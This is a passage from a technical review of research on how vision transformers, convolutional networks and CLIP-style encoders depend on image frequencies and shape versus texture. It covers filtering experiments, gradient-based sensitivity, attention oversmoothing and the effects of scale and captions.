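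The transformers also differed from one another. Swin-B, which limits attention to local windows and works at several scales, performed about as well as ViT-B on low frequencies but better on high ones. Two other designs, one of which includes an operation similar to convolution, showed the same pattern. Training ViT-B to imitate a convolutional network raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 83.6%, mainly by improving its use of high frequencies.

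Augmentation also affected frequency reliance. CutMix helped ViT-B most on low-frequency images and least on high-frequency ones, while RandAugment did the reverse. Comparing a transformer trained with CutMix to a ResNet trained without it would therefore not separate the effect of architecture from that of training, as with occlusion.

If ViT-B makes poor use of high frequencies, learning to use them should improve it. Bai, Yuan and colleagues tested this with mild adversarial training, in which the network learned from both ordinary and slightly altered photographs, then finished on ordinary photographs alone. When the alterations contained only low frequencies, accuracy was 81.9%, no better than before. When they contained only high frequencies, accuracy rose to 83.0%, and the network also did better on high-pass images. Unrestricted alterations, which were concentrated at high frequencies,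 gave 83.2%. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation reached 82.4%.

This is good evidence that the transformer had been missing useful fine detail. ResNet-50 gained only 0.4 points, compared with 1.2 for ViT-B, which fits the claim that convolutional networks already use more of this detail. But ResNet-50 had a different training schedule, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The result seems to contradict the 2019 finding that adversarial training makes networks less responsive to high frequencies and less accurate on clean images, but the training was different. Bai, Yuan and colleagues used changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 and kept ordinary photographs in the training throughout. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always affect frequency use in the same way.

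The unrestricted version of their training also raised ViT-B's accuracy on stylized images from 21.8% to 24.7%, so greater use of high frequencies did not have to come at the expense of shape. Swin-B, however, was more accurate than ViT-B on ordinary photographs and high-pass images but less accurate on stylized ones, at 15.7%.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction*, tested a wider range of pretrained networks on frequency-filtered images. The networks included ResNets, ViT and Swin, along with MobileNetV3 and EfficientNets, which are convolutional networks designed for efficiency. All of them got most of their usable information from low and middle frequencies. Restoring higher frequencies to a 224-pixel image raised accuracy quickly up to about 56 cycles per image and slowly after that. All the networks performed poorly when only high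 frequencies remained.

Zhang and colleagues report that networks with higher overall accuracy do better at low and middle frequencies. ViT-B's advantage on low-pass images in the 2022 study may therefore simply reflect its higher accuracy. Its disadvantage on high-pass images doesn't fit that pattern, so it is better evidence for an effect of architecture.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the damage from filtering occurs because the network never saw filtered images in training. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and tested it on low-pass filtered images, then trained the same architecture from scratch on images filtered the same way.

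| Highest frequency kept (cycles per image) | Accuracy after ordinary training (%) | Accuracy after training on filtered images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| 85 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| 65 | 63.1 | 72.1 |
| 45 | 53.1 | 70.6 |

With almost nothing removed, the network's accuracy was 73.2%. Removing everything above 45 cycles lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by about 20 points, but the retrained network's by less than 3. Most of the information needed to tell the categories apart was still in the image, but the ordinary network had not learned to classify images with that information alone. Filter tests on pretrained networks therefore show a dependence produced by training, and they overstate how much the task requires fine detail. Part of the difference between ViT-B and the ResNets could likewise come from how they react to unfamiliar images.

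### Sensitivity measured from the gradient

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo measured a network's sensitivity to different frequencies without any filtering. They started from the gradient of the network's error with respect to each pixel. The gradient has the same dimensions as the image, so one can average it over the three colour channels and take its Fourier transform, *G*(*u*, *v*).

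Each value of *G* describes how strongly the error responds to a small change in the corresponding wave. Transforming the gradient gives the same result as calculating it for the waves directly, because a suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves lengths and angles.

Krishnamachari and colleagues then grouped the waves into rings by frequency. The sensitivity at frequency *k* is the share of the gradient's power in that ring:

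$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |G(u,v)|^2}$$

*r*(*u*, *v*) is the wave's frequency, rounded to a whole number of cycles per image. The denominator leaves out frequency zero, which is the image's average brightness. A network's Fourier sensitivity is the full list of these shares, averaged over 1,000 images.

Networks trained on ImageNet were generally sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. A ViT was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while InceptionV3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low ones. ResNet-18 was sensitive across the spectrum, but less so at the highest frequencies. These differences may reflect architecture, but they could also reflect training, which differed between these ready-made models as it did in the 2021 comparisons.

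The evidence that the dataset has an effect is clearer. Networks based on ResNet-50 were most sensitive to high frequencies after training on CIFAR-10, and to low frequencies after training on SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs. Adversarial training shifted sensitivity towards low frequencies on every dataset and architecture tested.

*P*ₖ is a share, so it shows how a network's sensitivity is distributed across frequencies but not how large it is. A ViT could have a greater share at high frequencies than a ResNet and still respond less to them in absolute terms. Higher-frequency rings also contain more waves. The ring at 56 cycles has about four times as many as the ring at 14, so a network that responded equally to every wave would appear about four times as sensitive at 56 cycles.

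### Sensitivity without reliance

The filtering results suggest that ViTs use high frequencies poorly, while the gradient results show that one ViT is sensitive to them. Both can be true because filtering removes everything the photograph contains in a frequency band, whereas the gradient measures the response to an equally small change in each frequency component.

Suppose a network's score is the strength of a wave at 14 cycles plus twice the strength of a wave at 56 cycles. The network is twice as sensitive to the finer wave, which therefore accounts for 80% of the gradient's power. But the coarser wave is about four times as strong in a typical photograph, so it adds 4 units to the score for every 2 from the finer wave. Removing the coarser wave would lower the score twice as much as removing the finer one, even though most of the measured sensitivity is at the higher frequency.

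An experiment by Krishnamachari and colleagues shows the same separation between sensitivity and dependence in real networks. They trained ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet categories with a penalty that pushed the network's sensitivity into a chosen band. Penalizing sensitivity below about 75 cycles per image produced a network that was most sensitive to high frequencies but did not depend on them much more than a network with ordinary training. When they removed everything above 37 cycles per image from the test images, it still classified 78.2% correctly, compared with 77.2% for the ordinary network.

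Sensitivity and reliance are related, however. When the penalty pushed sensitivity towards low frequencies instead, the same filter reduced accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, compared with 84.6% to 77.2% after ordinary training. The difference was much larger on CIFAR-10. With only frequencies up to 5 cycles left, the ordinary network scored 18.6%, while the network trained with the low-frequency penalty scored 78.3%.

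Bai, Yuan and colleagues used the heat-map method of Yin and colleagues and found that their ordinary ViT-B was highly sensitive to added high-frequency waves, although it classified poorly from high frequencies alone. Their adversarial training made it less sensitive to those waves, even though the version limited to high-frequency alterations had improved its use of fine detail. The network may have learned to distinguish useful fine detail from irrelevant patterns at similar frequencies.

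That explanation is plausible but untested, partly because "high frequency" covered different ranges in the two experiments. The heat maps stop at 31 cycles in each direction, while the high-frequency alterations used in training contained only waves above 107 cycles in at least one direction. The researchers made heat maps only for ViT-B, so their evidence that transformers and convolutional networks differ comes from filtering alone.

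## 2022 to 2026: what self-attention and convolution do to frequencies inside a network

Bai, Yuan and colleagues suggested that ViT-B classifies poorly from high frequencies because stacked self-attention layers act as a repeated low-pass filter. This idea rests on a mathematical proof, and measurements in trained networks partly support it. The proof and the measurements concern differences between patch vectors, but most of an image's fine detail lies inside the patches. A network can therefore smooth out the differences between patches and still classify by fine detail.

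### Attention as a weighted average

Researchers call the vector for each patch a token. A self-attention layer computes a score *p*ᵢⱼ for each pair of tokens and turns the scores into the weights it uses to mix them:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{p_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{p_{ik}}}, \qquad z_i' = \sum_j a_{ij}\, z_j$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes each token's weights add up to 1.

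Suppose a self-attention layer replaces each of four tokens with 0.4 times itself plus 0.2 times each of the others. Let the tokens be the single numbers 9, 5, 3 and 3, which average 5. The first becomes 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × (5 + 3 + 3) = 5.8, and the others become 5, 4.6 and 4.6. The average is still 5, but the first token now exceeds it by 0.8 instead of 4. The layer keeps the constant part, which is the average, and multiplies the variation around it by 0.2. A second layer of the same kind would leave 4% of the original variation.

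Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* that something similar happens with any set of attention weights. If all the tokens are equal, averaging leaves them unchanged. If they differ, applying the same weights repeatedly makes the differences die away. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices with positive entries. The proof extends to stacks of layers with different weights, because the product of several such matrices is another matrix with positive weights that add up to 1.

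This proof counts only the constant part as low frequency and everything else as high frequency, even a slow change from one side of the image to the other. An ordinary low-pass filter removes fine variation before coarse variation, but attention doesn't always do so. For example, in a row of four tokens, the first and third might each put an attention weight of 0.49 on themselves and on each other, and 0.01 on each of the remaining two. If the second and fourth split their weights the same way, favouring themselves and each other, the values 9, 1, 7 and 3 become 7.88, 2.12, 7.88 and 2.12. The alternation between neighbours, the finest pattern possible with four tokens, keeps 96% of its amplitude, while the difference between the first and third tokens, a coarser pattern, disappears.

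Real attention can behave like this because its weights depend on what the patches contain. If patches of a dog attend mostly to each other, and patches of the grass behind it do the same, attention smooths each region but leaves the boundary between them sharp.

### What the proof leaves open

A transformer also has skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. In the first example, this multiplies the constant part by 2 and the other variation by 1.2. The variation now grows, but its ratio to the constant part is multiplied by 0.6 at each layer. After 12 layers, that ratio would be about 0.2% of its original value, compared with about four billionths without skip connections.

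This calculation assumes that the layer adds the average to its input. But the network first multiplies the averaged vectors by learned value and projection matrices, which can reverse the sign. If the layer subtracts the average instead, the constant part cancels and the remaining variation shrinks to 0.8 of its size, so the layer is high-pass.

A layer usually has several attention heads, each with its own weights, and subtracting one head's average from another's also cancels the constant part. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that multi-head attention can only act as a low-pass filter is therefore too strong. Park and Kim (2022) likewise point out in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* that the proof for the attention weights does not guarantee that whole attention blocks are low-pass.

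Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, studied oversmoothing in theory and in existing pretrained models. They found that tokens sometimes become more alike with depth, but not inevitably. Whether they do depends on the eigenvalues of the value and projection weights, which describe how those weights stretch, shrink or reverse different patterns.

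Wang, Zheng and colleagues also give an upper limit on the variation left after one attention layer. With *n* tokens and scores between −*α* and *α*, a single head multiplies the variation by at most

$$\|W_V\| \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}$$

where ‖*W*ᵥ‖ is the most that the value weights can stretch a vector. The square root is never below 1. For 196 tokens and *α* = 1 it is about 2.7, so the formula guarantees shrinkage only if the value weights reduce every vector to less than about 37% of its length. Larger scores make the condition stricter. The limit thus doesn't settle how much smoothing happens in a trained network.

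AttnScale, a method from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, counteracts smoothing by splitting the attention weights into a plain average and a remainder, then letting the network learn how much to amplify the remainder. In the first example, multiplying the remainder by 5 would restore all the variation. AttnScale raised the ImageNet accuracy of a 12-layer DeiT-S from 79.8% to 80.7%. FeatScale, which rescales the layer's output instead, raised it to 80.9%.

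These gains suggest that the network benefits from keeping more variation between patches. But the methods helped a 24-layer DeiT-S slightly less, raising its accuracy from 80.5% to 81.1% with one and 81.3% with the other. If smoothing that builds up with depth were the main problem, the deeper network should have gained more.

### Convolution can smooth or sharpen

A convolution can be low-pass or high-pass, depending on its filter, although researchers often contrast low-pass attention with high-pass convolution. In one dimension, the filter (1, 2, 1)/4 replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. It leaves a constant row unchanged and turns an alternating row of 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros, so it is low-pass. The filter (−1, 2, −1) doubles each value and subtracts both neighbours. It turns a constant row into zeros and makes the alternating row four times as strong,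 so it is high-pass.

For a wave that repeats every *k* positions, the two filters multiply its strength by

$$\frac{1+\cos(2\pi/k)}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2-2\cos(2\pi/k)$$

Convolutional networks learn their filter weights, which can be negative, so the design doesn't force the network to favour either end of the spectrum.

The width of the filter may still matter. *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception* (Yun, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compared convolution and attention by treating the positions in a 16-by-16 grid as nodes in a graph. In 240 simulations with random weights, small filters let through low frequencies and some middle and high ones, while larger filters and attention were low-pass. This could help explain why convolutional networks with wider filters became more robust in the 2022 experiments, but training may produce filters quite different from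 these random ones.

### Measurements in trained networks

Park and Kim measured how frequencies change across the layers of trained networks, mainly a ResNet-50 and a tiny ViT. They trained both from scratch with the same kinds of heavy augmentation. After each layer, they applied a Fourier transform to the grid of features and compared the strength of the highest frequency with that of the constant (zero-frequency) component.

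In the ViT, attention layers almost always lowered this ratio, except early in the network, where they raised it. The MLPs, small networks that process each token separately between attention layers, also raised it. The ResNet's convolutional layers tended to raise it too. Two other transformers, Swin and PiT, generally followed the ViT's pattern.

MLPs can amplify high frequencies without comparing neighbouring tokens because they are nonlinear. For example, if the tokens' values follow a smooth wave, replacing the negative values with zero creates sharp corners, which contain higher frequencies. Convolutional networks apply similar functions between their filters, so the rise in the ResNet need not come from the filters themselves.

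Training also affects these internal frequencies. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) found that high-frequency content in a ResNet-18's features increased with depth, but that an adversarially trained version had less of it. They then added a module that weakens high frequencies in the features relative to low ones. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 47.4% to 49.3% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.1% to 82.9%. The frequencies inside a network therefore affect its behaviour, although they are frequencies of features rather than of the image.

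Park and Kim also added noise to the images, one frequency band at a time. High-frequency noise harmed the ResNet more than the ViT, while low-frequency noise harmed the ViT more. They concluded that attention relies on low frequencies and shape, and convolution on high frequencies and texture. That conclusion is too strong, because noise tests measure sensitivity rather than reliance, and coarse textures contain low frequencies. The result may not hold for all ViTs, since Bai, Yuan and colleagues found that their ViT-B, which is much larger than Park and Kim's ViT, was highly sensitive to high-frequency waves.

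### Fine detail inside the patches

A 224-pixel image split into 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. The finest pattern a row of tokens can hold alternates from one token to the next, so it repeats every 32 pixels, or 7 cycles per image. A row of pixels can hold up to 112 cycles, and in the 2023 filtering experiments, networks gained accuracy quickly from frequencies up to about 56 cycles per image.

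This finer detail enters through the patch embedding, the first layer of the network. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels contains 768 numbers, which the patch embedding multiplies by a learned matrix to produce a token. In ViT-B, the token also has 768 numbers, so this step can preserve all the information in the patch. Each token then contains the fine detail from its patch.

An attention layer that is low-pass across tokens can preserve a high image frequency and remove a low one. For example, if faint stripes cover the whole image and repeat every 4 pixels (56 cycles per image), exactly four fit across each patch, so they add the same amount to every token. Attention keeps what is constant across tokens, including these stripes. Shading that completes one cycle across the image makes the tokens differ, and attention may smooth that difference away.

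Stripes with 57 cycles per image don't fit evenly into the patches, so their position shifts slightly from one patch to the next. After the patch embedding, their contribution to the tokens goes through only one cycle across the image. A low frequency in the token grid can thus come from a low or a high frequency in the image.

The same problem complicates comparisons between architectures. The grid inside a ResNet-50 shrinks from 56 positions across to 7, so the highest frequency that fits falls from 28 cycles per image to 3. In a ViT with 16-pixel patches, it is 7 throughout. Park and Kim's "highest frequency" therefore refers to different scales in the two networks.

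Tests on filtered images suggest that ViTs depend less on high frequencies. Besides the results of Bai, Yuan and colleagues, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that removing high frequencies affects convolutional networks more than ViTs. Attention could cause this difference by removing fine detail, but the patch embedding might instead discard that detail before attention begins, or training might teach later layers to ignore it. The patch embedding is a plausible cause because a ResNet with 16-pixel patches and no attention matched DeiT-S on stylized images, though stylized images don't isolate frequency.

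### Contrastive and masked-image training

The training objective can change how the same transformer handles frequencies. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two ViT-B models trained on ImageNet without labels. One used MoCo v3, a contrastive method that, like SimCLR, compares altered copies of an image. The other used SimMIM, which hides patches and trains the network to fill them in.

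In the later layers of the contrastive model, attention reached further across the image and often traced the outline of an object. It also became almost the same for every token. If all tokens use the same attention weights, they all receive the same average, and only the skip connection keeps them different. Park and colleagues found that these layers shifted all tokens of an image by nearly the same amount, which made images easier to tell apart but did little to distinguish the patches within an image.

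Attention in the masked-image model stayed more local and differed between tokens. This makes sense because the network has to predict what belongs in each place, whereas the contrastive objective only requires one good vector for the whole image.

The Fourier measurements matched this difference. High frequencies were weaker in the contrastive model's features than in the masked-image model's. The masked-image model's last layers also reduced high frequencies, perhaps because they had started acting as a decoder, turning features back into pixels. In MAE, a masked-image method with a separate decoder, only the last of the main network's later layers reduced high frequencies.

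Park and colleagues then tested the models by fitting linear classifiers to their features. High-frequency noise in the images lowered the masked-image model's accuracy more than the contrastive model's. On stylized images, the contrastive model relied more on shape than either the masked-image model or a ViT trained with labels. Fine-tuning the whole network for classification gave similar results.

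This is good evidence that architecture alone doesn't determine sensitivity to high frequencies, since both models were ViT-B networks pretrained on ImageNet. It's weaker evidence about the effect of the training objective, because the standard recipe for MoCo v3 blurs and recolours images, while SimMIM's mostly crops and flips them. Training a network to give similar vectors to sharp and blurred copies of an image directly discourages reliance on fine detail. Hermann and colleagues had already found that augmentation could explain why a contrastive model was less texture-biased than a supervised one.

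Park and colleagues also trained a network on a weighted sum of the two objectives, and at some weightings it classified better than a model trained on either one alone. With a weight of 0.2 on the contrastive loss, the early layers amplified high frequencies and the later ones reduced them. A network can therefore use fine detail in its early layers and still produce a smoother final representation.

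### Reading frequency bands from CLIP and DINOv2

Kitessa and Zhao applied their linear probes to greyscale versions of 10,000 images from ImageNet and 10,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each of 12 frequency bands, they fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to predict the band's share of an image's power, excluding average brightness. They fitted it on 80% of the images and scored it on the rest by the correlation between predicted and true shares, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The table shows the average score over all 12 bands for ImageNet.

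| Encoder | Patch embedding | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

Scores were highest in the middle of each network, and the results on COCO were similar. From the middle to the last layer, scores fell by about the same amount in every band. This suggests that the later layers don't mainly remove fine detail, since that should have lowered scores most in the highest bands.

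The upper six bands are also too fine for the 16-by-16 token grid of CLIP ViT-L/14 to represent as differences between tokens, even along diagonals. The probes could still predict these bands well from the middle layer, which suggests that information about detail inside patches reaches at least that layer.

Kitessa and Zhao suggest that the patch embedding scores low because it acts like a low-pass filter, but they averaged the embeddings over all patches before fitting the probe, which may itself explain the low scores. Because the patch embedding is linear, this gives the same result as embedding the average patch. With a 16-by-16 grid, a wave cancels out in that average unless its number of cycles in each direction is a multiple of 16. Only about one wave in 256 survives the averaging, though the separate tokens could still contain the fine detail.

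The last step differs between the encoders. CLIP ends with a learned projection into the space it shares with captions, which in ViT-L/14 reduces the vector from 1,024 numbers to 768. Any such reduction might lower the probe's score, so Kitessa and Zhao compared it with 20 random projections to the same size. They calculated the share of the score that each projection lost and subtracted the average loss from the random ones:

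$$\text{residual loss} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{before}} - \alpha_{\text{after}}}{\alpha_{\text{before}}} - \text{average loss from random projections}$$

Here *α* is the probe's score for one band. For CLIP, the residual loss stayed within about ±0.035 in every band. Training CLIP to match images to captions may well affect which frequencies it represents, but this final projection doesn't seem to favour any of them.

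For DINOv2, the residual loss was between about 0.10 and 0.22, and it was largest at low to middle frequencies. DINOv2's vector stays the same size, so Kitessa and Zhao used random rotations as the baseline. But rotating the features doesn't change ridge regression's predictions or the score, so the residual loss for DINOv2 is just the ordinary loss.

The CLIP and DINOv2 measurements also cover different kinds of steps. Both encoders have patch tokens and a class token, which collects information about the whole image. Kitessa and Zhao used CLIP's class token before and after the projection, but for DINOv2 they compared the average of the patch tokens with the class token in the same layer. CLIP's class token might also be harder to read than the average of its patch tokens, so the results don't establish a difference between the two training methods.

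The information a probe reads from these encoders may play little part in recognition, as with the shape information in AlexNet. Twelve numbers are enough to give the share of power in every band, but they don't describe how the waves line up. Shifting the waves at random can make an object unrecognizable without changing any of those shares. To find out whether a classifier uses the information, researchers would have to remove it from the features and measure the effect on accuracy. Kitessa and Zhao acknowledge that their study is observational and propose interventions as future work. Researchers can also read traces of the camera and file format from CLIP's features, and the same caution applies to those.

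### Frequency profiles that persist after fine-tuning

In August 2026, Cui, Su and colleagues asked in *HAFI-VLM* whether pretrained encoders adjust their use of frequencies to the images and the task. They studied three large ViTs: CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained with labels. For each layer, they arranged the tokens in their grid and calculated the share of power in low, middle and high frequencies.

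Each encoder had its own profile across the layers, which stayed nearly the same on six benchmarks, from texture recognition to reading text, even though the images had quite different spectra. CLIP's profile also changed little when Cui and colleagues retrained the whole encoder on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They call this stability "spectral response rigidity". The three encoders have similar architectures, so the differences between their profiles probably come mostly from pretraining, which fits the earlier comparison of contrastive and masked-image models.

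An encoder may use different image frequencies for different tasks even if its profile is stable. The profile's "high" frequencies are high only relative to the token grid. For a 224-pixel image with 14-pixel patches, the highest frequency the grid can represent is 8 cycles per image along a row, which is too low to capture the strokes of small letters. Fine-tuning could change how the tokens represent those strokes without changing the profile.

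The profile might also depend heavily on a few unusual tokens. Kitessa and Zhao mention earlier work showing that large ViTs can develop tokens with very large values, which store information about the whole image rather than about their own patch. A single large value in a grid spreads power evenly over all frequencies. A few such tokens could therefore make the profiles of very different images look alike, and Cui and colleagues' analysis doesn't rule this out.

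Vision-language models pass an image encoder's output to a language model to answer questions about images. The encoder usually produces the same tokens whether the question concerns the whole scene or a small label. Some researchers argue that this rigidity is a problem, so they added a second branch that splits the image into low, middle and high frequencies and sets how much of each to feed into the encoder based on the question. They also adapted the first layers of the language model.

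These changes raised the score of LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built on CLIP, on questions about scanned documents from 24.9 to 31.4, compared with ordinary fine-tuning under the same settings. The newer Qwen2.5-VL, which already scored 95.1, gained 1 point. The added branch gives the model another way to access fine detail, so it could have helped LLaVA even if the encoder's fixed profile did not cause its errors.

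## 2021 to 2026: larger models, larger datasets and language supervision

Most of the networks that researchers compared in 2021 and 2022 were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. By then, laboratories were also training networks on hundreds of millions of images, often with captions instead of labels. Some of these networks relied much more on shape, and the largest came close enough to human shape bias that some observers considered the problem solved. But size, data and captions usually changed together, so their separate effects are hard to identify. Later comparisons suggest that shape bias also depends on patch size, fine-tuning and, in models that answer questions, the wording of the question.

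### Dataset size and robustness

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 networks on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs with varying amounts of noise or blur. Ninety people classified the same images in 85,120 laboratory trials. The networks' training sets ranged from 1 million to about 1 billion images.

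The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the test sets, although people saw each image for only a fifth of a second. Training set size made the biggest difference. Convolutional networks trained on 14 million, 300 million and 940 million images all did better than a small vision transformer trained on 1 million. With equal amounts of data, transformers did better than standard convolutional networks, and a large one trained on 14 million images exceeded average human accuracy. The networks trained on more data also differed in size and in how their images were labeled, so dataset size may not explain all of the improvement.

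Networks with a higher shape bias weren't always more robust. None of the networks matched the human shape-bias score, but those that came close included five ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training. The ones with stronger adversarial training had a higher shape bias but coped worse with ordinary image damage. Rotating the images by 90 degrees cut the five networks' accuracy by 50%. A network can therefore behave more like people on cue-conflict images while behaving less like them on other images.

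Geirhos and colleagues also found that training without labels made little difference by itself. Three SimCLR networks did unusually well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass images, but so did supervised networks trained with the same augmentation. This matches what Hermann and colleagues had found for texture bias.

### A transformer with 22 billion parameters

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) describes ViT-22B, which came much closer to the human shape bias than earlier networks. ViT-22B has about 250 times as many parameters as ViT-B. It was trained on JFT, a dataset of around 4 billion images, roughly 3,000 times as many as ImageNet, with semi-automatic labels from 30,000 categories. A version fine-tuned on ImageNet at 384 by 384 pixels had a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people, so it still chose texture about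 three times as often as they did.

Larger models also kept improving on unusual photographs after ImageNet accuracy had nearly stopped rising. With a linear classifier on frozen features, ViT-22B scored 89.5% on ImageNet, compared with 89.3% for ViT-e, an earlier model with 3.9 billion parameters. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, ViT-22B scored 74.3% and ViT-e scored 71.5%.

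Some people took the 87% figure to mean that reliance on high-frequency detail was peculiar to convolutional networks and disappears at scale. Others replied that as models grew, researchers also changed their architecture and training to close the gap between models and people, so size might not be the cause.

Tuning towards shape is unlikely to explain ViT-22B's high shape bias. Dehghani and colleagues changed the architecture to keep training stable and fast. Their only augmentations were random crops and horizontal flips, and Hermann and colleagues had found that random cropping lowers shape bias. The score could still depend on the choice of version, since they fine-tuned models at 384, 518 and 560 pixels and resolution affects the shape bias of other networks. Tuning towards shape is a more plausible explanation for earlier high scores, many of which came from stylized or adversarial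 training.

ViT-22B's shape bias of 87% doesn't measure how the network uses frequencies. The model also combined an unusually large network with an unusually large dataset, so its score can't show the separate effects of network size and dataset size.

### Model size, data and captions

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, came closer to separating these factors. They compared supervised versions of ConvNeXt and ViT, trained on labels, with CLIP versions trained on captions. The supervised networks were trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet. The base-size CLIP networks were trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images, and the larger ones on LAION-2B, which has 2 billion. The table gives each network's shape bias in percent.

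| Network | Training | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Labels | 31.6 | 33.3 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| ViT | Labels | 35.0 | 39.8 | 51.3 | 57.1 |
| ConvNeXt | Captions | – | 45.9 | 56.9 | 67.0 |
| ViT | Captions | – | 46.4 | 53.9 | 58.5 |

The supervised networks give the clearest evidence that model size matters, because they all learned from the same images. Shape bias was 22 points higher in a ViT with 632 million parameters than in one with 22 million, and 10 points higher in a ConvNeXt with 350 million than in one with 50 million.

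The CLIP versions had a higher shape bias at every size, but the difference was much larger for ConvNeXt than for ViT. At base size, the difference was 12.6 points for ConvNeXt and 6.6 for ViT, which almost closed the gap between the architectures. At the largest size, it was 25.7 points for ConvNeXt and only 1.4 for ViT. The most shape-biased network in the comparison was convolutional, which counts against the idea that texture bias is specific to convolution.

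These differences don't isolate the effect of captions, because the CLIP networks were also trained on more images, which were probably more varied, and weren't fine-tuned on ImageNet.

The number of training images may have only a limited effect on shape bias. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 51 CLIP networks with 127 ImageNet classifiers. One of the CLIP networks, a ViT-L/14 (a large ViT with 14-pixel patches) trained on 80 million LAION images, had a shape bias of 54%. Vishniakov and colleagues measured almost the same shape bias, 53.9%, for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, which has 25 times as many images. The two research teams may have used different prompts, and a network with a smaller training set can be trained on each image more often. Still, if dataset size were the main influence, the two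 results would probably differ visibly.

The source of the training images also matters. Tu and colleagues tested networks on ImageNet photographs that show an object in an unusual way. At the same overall accuracy, networks trained on LAION did better when the object's shape was unusual, while those trained on OpenAI's original CLIP dataset did better with unusual poses and backgrounds. Networks trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend. But datasets can differ in more than diversity, such as in how their captions describe objects, so this comparison doesn't show that diversity itself has an effect.

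Even the CLIP networks had trouble with unusual textures in ordinary photographs. Vishniakov and colleagues divided each network's error rate on photographs with a particular unusual feature by its overall error rate. For all four base-size networks, this ratio was highest when the feature was the object's texture. The ratio was lower for the CLIP networks than for the supervised ones, but the CLIP networks also made more errors overall, which tends to lower the ratio.

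### Convolutional CLIP encoders

Tu and colleagues report that CLIP networks have a strong shape bias even when their image encoder is convolutional. But Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found a weak shape bias in OpenAI's convolutional encoders. It was about 21% for CLIP's ResNet-50, slightly below the 22% of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, and about 25% for CLIP's ResNet-101. CLIP's ViT-L/14 had a shape bias of about 60%.

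Both findings can be right, because they concern different networks. Tu and colleagues' convolutional group includes both ConvNeXts and modified ResNets, and the CLIP ConvNeXts in the table above scored between 46% and 67%. High ConvNeXt scores could therefore hide low ResNet scores in the same group.

It's less clear why the two kinds of convolutional network differ so much. ConvNeXt has a patch-based first layer and wide filters, which made convolutional networks more robust in the 2022 experiments. But the ConvNeXts were also larger than the ResNet-50 and were trained on LAION instead of OpenAI's images.

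Caption supervision alone doesn't produce a shape bias. CLIP's ResNet-50 was trained with the same objective and data as CLIP's ViT-L/14 but scored 39 points lower on shape bias. The ViT is also several times larger, so the gap combines the effects of architecture and size.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

A network can lose much of its shape bias when it learns a new task. Gavrikov and colleagues measured a shape bias of 59.8% for a CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images and 32.1% for a version fine-tuned on ImageNet. Both networks chose either the shape or the texture class for about 83% of the images, so the drop was not simply due to more errors. Calculated from the reported scores, the share of all images assigned to the shape class fell from about 50% to 27%, and the share assigned to the texture class rose from about 34% to 56%.

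The cause might be ImageNet's photographs or the way the network learns from them. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning two CLIP networks on ImageNet in several ways. Standard fine-tuning trains the network to predict category labels. Contrastive fine-tuning keeps CLIP's original task and matches each photograph to a text that names its category. The paper also tested CoOp, which learns better prompts, and Tip-Adapter, which adds a small module that uses labelled examples. Neither changes the image encoder. The table gives shape bias in percent.

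| Further training | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 47.3 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 40.1 | 34.5 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 56.1 | 44.8 |
| CoOp | 54.9 | 47.2 |
| Tip-Adapter | 57.9 | 48.7 |

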